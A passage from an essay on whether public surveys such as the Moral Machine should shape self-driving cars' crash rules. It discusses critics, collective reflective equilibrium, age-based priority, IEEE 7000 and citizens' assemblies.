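1. Machines that distribute harm need public acceptance.
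2. People will accept such machines only if they can endorse the rules the machines follow.
3. Surveys show which rules people can endorse.
4. Therefore surveys should shape the rules.

### Does a machine need public approval?

In *The Moral Psychology of AI*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan support the first premise with a problem they call the "Ethical Opt-Out". The best rules philosophers could work out for a car would save nobody if people refused to use cars that followed them. This is a constraint on anything people can choose not to buy. But a pedestrian can't opt out of a car that somebody else has bought, and governments can put pressure on buyers. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) suggests that if people avoid the more ethical car, the state can offer them incentives or even coerce them.

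The evidence for the second premise is mixed. People rely on plenty of machines whose rules they have never seen, such as the software that fires an airbag. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) tested whether crash dilemmas put people off self-driving cars and found no sign that they do, but added that people may still dislike particular solutions to them. That fits the earlier survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people were much less interested in buying a self-driving car if the law required it to minimise casualties.

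Both premises are about whether the public will accept a rule, not whether the rule is right. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* makes this objection, arguing that the Moral Machine has very little to do with ethics and is essentially a market survey of whether people will accept a dangerous technology.

### Harris and Etienne

In "The Immoral Machine", John Harris, a British philosopher known for his work on medical ethics, attacked the conclusion. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane quote him calling the experiment "useless". He found it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences, sampled in this way, might settle who lives and who dies. Savulescu (2025) writes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that Harris thinks anyone who solves a moral dilemma must show that they weighed the circumstances and found persuasive reasons for one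 outcome. A percentage is not such a reason, so if a car kills an old man and his daughter asks why, telling her that Moral Machine visitors spared the younger group three times out of four would not answer her question.

Harris would rely on moral theory instead. Savulescu and colleagues reply that philosophers don't agree on a theory. In the trolley problem, utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, would divert the trolley. Some philosophers who put duties first say diverting it is wrong, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin so that all six people on the tracks have an equal chance. A policymaker could pick whichever theory matched their own prejudices. The theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions come from a small number of philosophers, whose answers shift with the wording of a question just as other people's do.

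This reply shows that philosophers' intuitions need checking too. It doesn't show that a moral view is justified because many people hold it, and Savulescu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat a widely shared intuition as evidence that can lose its force if it turns out to come from prejudice. Harris is therefore right that surveys can't settle moral questions, but his argument doesn't rule out using them as evidence.

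The philosopher Hubert Etienne also disputes the third premise. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020), he warns against using the Moral Machine to decide what cars ought to do. Rigley (2022), in a summary with the same title, considers the article's best point to be its distinction between describing what people believe and prescribing what they should do. The experiment began as description, but it inspired voting systems meant to guide machines. Participants gave first reactions without reasoning with each other, and Etienne writes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

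The third premise is doubtful even without Etienne's argument. Bigman and Gray found that many people choose equal treatment when it is offered, so a survey without that option can't show which rule people endorse. A better questionnaire would fix this fault but not the lack of reasoning.

Etienne also fears that the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when a machine applies the result of a vote, because the machine is not a moral agent. A law can partly prevent this by making somebody answerable for the car, as Britain's does with the authorised self-driving entity. But a company might still defend a bad rule by saying that the public chose it, and millions of anonymous visitors to a website can't be held to account. Etienne goes further in the abstract of a talk, calling theories of computational social choice, which include voting systems for machines, a great danger to democracies.

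His own solution is to leave ethical decisions to human drivers. That is hard to accept, since a driver with half a second before a crash doesn't reason or debate either. He also argues that self-driving cars would not save more people, only different people. But if the cars cut yearly deaths from 100 to 20, 80 more people survive each year, even if some of the 20 would have lived with human drivers. Rigley also finds this part of the article less compelling.

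### The advisory defence

Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, give public opinion a smaller role than their critics suggest. They agree that experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, but they want those experts to know what the public thinks. The experts might then follow the public's view, use it to break a tie, or reject it and prepare an explanation. Critics also object that survey answers don't match behaviour. The researchers reply that they never wanted cars to copy human drivers. People can say calmly what they would like a car to do, and engineers can program a car to do it, though they could not program a panicking driver.

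*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by the same team in Behavioral Scientist, calls this role "modest yet valuable". It compares online experiments with what American policymakers already use. Opinion polls cost a lot to run on a large scale and rarely show why people answer as they do. Federal agencies also invite public comments on draft regulations, but they mostly hear from people who already follow the subject, and the drafts can be too technical for anyone else. A website that people enjoy using reaches many more people, although the Moral Machine did not record their reasons either.

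Harris's objection largely misses this version of the argument, since advice doesn't have to be a justification. But using public opinion as a tie-breaker is more than advice. Behavioral Scientist reads the German Ethics Commission's rule on the number of victims as two contradictory opinions in one recommendation, and suggests that experts in such a position might turn to citizens' preferences. The public overwhelmingly prefers to save more people. If that preference had broken the commission's tie, it would have settled the hardest question the commission faced, which was whether a car may kill a bystander to save a group. Letting public opinion decide whenever the experts are split gives it a good deal of power in the cases where a mistake is most serious.

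### Standing

Seth Baum, who has written on social choice in AI, identifies three problems in making a machine follow society's ethical views: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that society has no single view to discover, so the designers have to settle all three before the machine can learn anything. They can't leave these questions to a vote, because somebody must first decide who votes.

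An example from Awad and colleagues shows that the choice of program can depend on whose judgements count. In it, conventional cars kill 100 people, of whom 80 are passengers and 20 are cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each reduce the total to 20. Program A kills 15 passengers and five cyclists, while Program B kills one passenger and 19 cyclists. If only buyers vote, they will probably choose B. Cyclists will choose A, because B saves just one of them. An expert who counts only total deaths has no reason to prefer either.

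Buyers have some claim to a say, since they pay for the car and ride in it. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, divide the decisions among national regulation, manufacturers' policies and buyers' moral attitudes. Their scheme is meant to recognise all stakeholders, yet a cyclist who owns no car can influence these decisions only through national regulation. Savulescu and colleagues reject letting owners program their own cars, because owners would save their families and people like themselves.

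People put at risk have the strongest claim to have their judgements count, because they could lose their lives without having agreed to the risk. Almost everybody belongs to this group, so asking all citizens comes close to asking those at risk. But it gives the same weight to someone who cycles every day and someone who never leaves the house on foot, and it leaves out foreign tourists, who are also at risk when they cross the road.

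Experts know things that citizens don't, such as how often a sensor mistakes a bin for a child. This is a reason to rely on them to predict what a rule would do, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much weight a cyclist's safety should get.

Some people cannot answer, such as the babies who appeared in the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Parents can speak for children, but many parents also drive and may want a car that gets them to work quickly. People with advanced dementia cannot answer either, and the preference for sparing the young would count against many of them. Appointing representatives helps a little, but a right that no vote can remove protects people more firmly, because it covers them even if nobody remembered to consult them.

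### How a food charity divided the votes

412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity whose voting algorithm came up earlier, had to decide in practice whose judgements should count. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped design an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing rules that gave points for factors such as poverty and travel distance. When a donation arrives, the models rank the possible recipients, a Borda count combines the rankings, and a staff member makes the final choice from the top of the list.

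The researchers asked participants how much say each group should have, and averaged the answers to set each group's voting power. Staff received just under half, recipient organisations about a quarter, volunteers about a fifth and donors about a tenth. Participants trusted the staff because the staff knew the whole operation.

This is a sensible way to run a food charity, and Lee and colleagues report that taking part made the procedure fairer and improved how the algorithm distributed food. But the weights depend more on knowledge than on exposure to harm. The organisations that go without food when the algorithm doesn't select them have about half as much say as the people who run the charity. For cars, the same reasoning might give a manufacturer nearly half the votes because it understands the software best, although it also profits from the result.

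The charity had the further advantage that its groups were small enough to find and interview, whereas nobody can assemble everyone who will ever cross a road in front of a self-driving car. The groups also shared a purpose, and a recipient who missed one delivery could get the next.

### Should the rules differ by country?

If the judgements that count are those of a country's own citizens, each country might have its own rules. The Moral Machine experiment found the same broad preferences in most countries, but their strength varied. Savulescu and colleagues point out that this variation matters to anyone who wants to program only the three strongest preferences. In Eastern countries, the preference for sparing people crossing legally was stronger than the preference for sparing the young, so the top three would be different there.

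Awad and colleagues suggest that the Netherlands and Singapore would accept cars that protect law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers, but that the same rule might "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. However, respondents in every country tended to spare the person who was crossing legally, and a somewhat weaker preference for a rule is hardly evidence of anger against it. Behavioral Scientist gives better advice: each government should survey a representative sample of its own people before it borrows guidelines from Europe.

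Speed limits are a useful comparison. Savulescu notes that the motorway limit is 130 km/h in France and 90 in Singapore, while parts of the German autobahn have none. Roads and traffic explain some of the difference, and so does how much people value safety, time and freedom. He denies that this makes ethics relative, because a limit of 100 km/h in a crowded city centre would be wrong anywhere. A country may choose for itself within the range of defensible limits.

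Rules for cars could likewise differ between countries. How long a car should wait behind a cyclist before overtaking is a trade-off between delay and risk, and countries can reasonably settle it differently. Judgements about jaywalking depend on facts as well as values, since a pedestrian in a city with few crossings may have no legal way to reach the other side. A car already has to follow each country's speed limits, so switching rules at the border is technically possible.

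It is less clear whether public support can justify rules that weigh people by age. Savulescu writes that some societies, such as those in East Asia, have no public preference for saving younger lives, although the Moral Machine found a weaker preference in its Eastern cluster rather than none. A government can't learn from a survey whether weighing people by age violates a right. If it does, a local majority in favour can't make it acceptable. If it is instead one defensible way to distribute unavoidable harm, societies may set different rules, as they do for speed limits.

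### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for turning survey data into policy. They adapt it from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which Delphi's makers also drew on. In their collective version, the public supplies the judgements about particular cases. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people compare those judgements with general principles.

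Savulescu and colleagues begin by screening the data. The sample should represent the whole population, and respondents should understand the question and have time to think. Answers that change with the order or wording of the questions don't count. Where possible, researchers should also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do. Savulescu and colleagues hope researchers could use small behavioural studies to correct large surveys, though the experiments with mice and electric shocks yielded no simple correction for trolley dilemmas.

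Screening also removes obvious prejudice. The Moral Machine had no question about whether a car should favour the respondent's own ethnic group. Savulescu and colleagues suspect that many people would have said yes, and they would discard that answer however popular it was.

The deliberators then test the remaining preferences against several ethical theories, without having to agree on which theory is true. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy, partly because people with different beliefs can then accept the policy for their own reasons. If most reasonable theories reject a preference, the deliberators drop it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject.

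What comes out is a proposal for the democratic process, so it binds nobody until a legislature or regulator adopts it.

### The preference for the young

Savulescu and colleagues apply this procedure to the Moral Machine's data. The preference for the young passes their screening because it held across demographic groups and did not depend on the written descriptions. That seems too lenient by their own standard. Removing the descriptions is a small change, whereas Bigman and Gray added a third option and most answers on age moved to it. Strict screening would require a better survey before letting the preference through.

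Savulescu and colleagues consider the preference for saving the young under three moral theories. A Kantian view based on equal dignity rules out any distinction by age. Utilitarianism favours the young because they have more life ahead of them. Under Rawls's contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, and most would presumably prefer to survive as the child with 70 years left.

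People seem to disregard small differences in life expectancy when choosing whom to save. In a study called the Intensive Care Lifeboat, participants chose which of two infants to save. They favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a rule might favour sparing a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but call for a coin toss between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

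So two theories out of three support some priority for the young. But the count depends on which theories are included, and Savulescu discusses others in his later article. Harris himself defended a "fair innings", under which everybody has an equal claim to be saved until about 70 and a weaker one afterwards. On another view, death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they have not yet carried out, which favours those in their thirties and forties.

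| Theory | A 10-year-old or an 80-year-old | A 10-year-old or a 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian equality | No preference | No preference |
| Utilitarianism | The 10-year-old | The 10-year-old, slightly |
| Contractualism | The 10-year-old | Perhaps a coin toss |
| Fair innings | The 10-year-old | No preference |
| Investment in plans | Unclear | The 20-year-old |

There is still decent support for taking a large difference in age into account, but not for a general rule of "spare the younger". The public seems to favour the young more than the theories allow. In surveys by Savulescu and others, people preferred to save the younger patient even when both would live equally long afterwards, as with a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason for that preference. One could argue that the younger person deserves more because they have had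 less life so far, but that argument relies on another theory.

Treating theories as votes also brings back Baum's problems, because somebody has to decide which theories have standing and how to combine them. Utilitarianism and contractualism may not be independent votes, since Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which people who didn't know who they would be often made similar choices to utilitarians. The procedure still leaves the deliberators with discretion, but it is better than a raw poll because they have to give reasons that others can attack.

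The method also lacks a full trial. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and a colleague designed a procedure for allocating scarce ventilators. Its compulsory first step directs ventilators to patients who are likely to survive and need them for a short time. Age is one of several factors that can then be considered. Savulescu says they surveyed the public extensively but did not try to bring the theories and public values into coherence, which is the method's central step.

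In Germany the legal ban would keep the age preference from becoming a rule, whatever the deliberators concluded. They could recommend a change, but parliament would have to pass it, and the constitutional court could strike it down. In a country without such a ban, the legislature could adopt a rule for large differences in age. Engineers would then have to build a car that can tell a child from an 80-year-old, which is easier than telling a 10-year-old from a 20-year-old.

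### From values to requirements: IEEE 7000

Whether a legislature bans or allows weighing by age, a manufacturer still has a lot to work out. In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published a standard for this work, IEEE 7000, which describes how a design team can turn people's values into engineering requirements.

The team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including those who never chose to use it. To avoid missing any values at stake, the team then considers the system's good and bad consequences, its effects on people's character, and the duties it involves. The company ranks the values and turns the important ones into what the standard calls ethical value requirements. Engineers translate these into technical requirements, look for ways the design could violate them, and keep a record that links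 each requirement to the value it is based on.

Here is how a team might handle three versions of the public's concern for the young.

| Value | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every life has equal worth | The emergency planner receives no estimate of anyone's age | Inspect the planner's inputs and simulate paired emergencies |
| Children need protection | The car detects a pedestrian 1.1 metres tall as early as it detects an adult | Measure detection distances on a track, by day and at night |
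| A child's life has priority | If the risks are equal, the car spares a child over a person above 70 | Simulate emergencies in which the car must endanger one of the two |

A manufacturer in Germany could adopt the first two but would have to drop the third. Its cars would then reflect the public's concern for children through better detection, and probably through lower speeds near schools, without ranking anybody in a crash. This may be most of what many respondents cared about, but the Moral Machine gave them no way to ask for a car that detects children sooner.

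The company decides all this, within the law. IEEE 7000 can require it to record which value it put first and why, so that an outsider can trace a line in the specification back to a choice somebody made. The standard does not prescribe which value should come first, so a company could follow it perfectly and still rank speed of travel above the safety of cyclists. A company is obliged to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it.

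### Surveys and citizens' assemblies

Collective reflective equilibrium collects the public's preferences through large surveys, and smaller groups of citizens then discuss them before policymakers do. These groups include citizens' juries and the larger citizens' assemblies. Organisers usually choose the members by lot so that they resemble the population. The members hear from experts, question them, argue with each other and make recommendations.

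The main objection to surveys is that they record people's moral opinions before they have thought much about them, when reasons can still change their answers. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients changed their opinions just by explaining them. An assembly that heard the arguments about old age and equal dignity might reach quite different conclusions from the Moral Machine's visitors, and it could explain why. By giving its reasons, it would also answer part of Harris's objection.

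The chief complaint against assemblies is that a few people speak for millions who never took part. If 60% of a 100-member assembly votes one way, that figure has a margin of error of about ten points as an estimate of public opinion, even if everyone invited attended. If 1% of the population uses wheelchairs, there is a 37% chance that a randomly chosen assembly of 100 has no wheelchair user. Organisers can reserve places to prevent this, but then they are deciding who has standing. They also choose the experts and write the briefing papers, and a confident speaker can sway the other members.

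An assembly's members may also stop resembling the public as they learn more. Suppose 70% of them end up opposing any priority for the young while most people outside still want it. The assembly's view suggests what the public might think if it had time to study the question, and the survey shows what the public thinks now. A government can learn more from the assembly about whether a rule is defensible, but it needs the survey to know how people will react when a car kills a child.

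Neither has the authority to bind anyone by itself. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 members were chosen to represent the public, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The change became law only after parliament put it to a referendum, about 66% of voters approved it, and parliament passed legislation.

Few countries will hold a referendum on details such as how much room a car should give a cyclist, but many decisions about cars are small enough for an assembly to advise on and a parliament to approve. For example, Britain's draft safety principles don't specify the largest acceptable increase in risk to any group of road users. An assembly that included cyclists, wheelchair users and representatives for children could recommend a figure, and Parliament could then vote on it.
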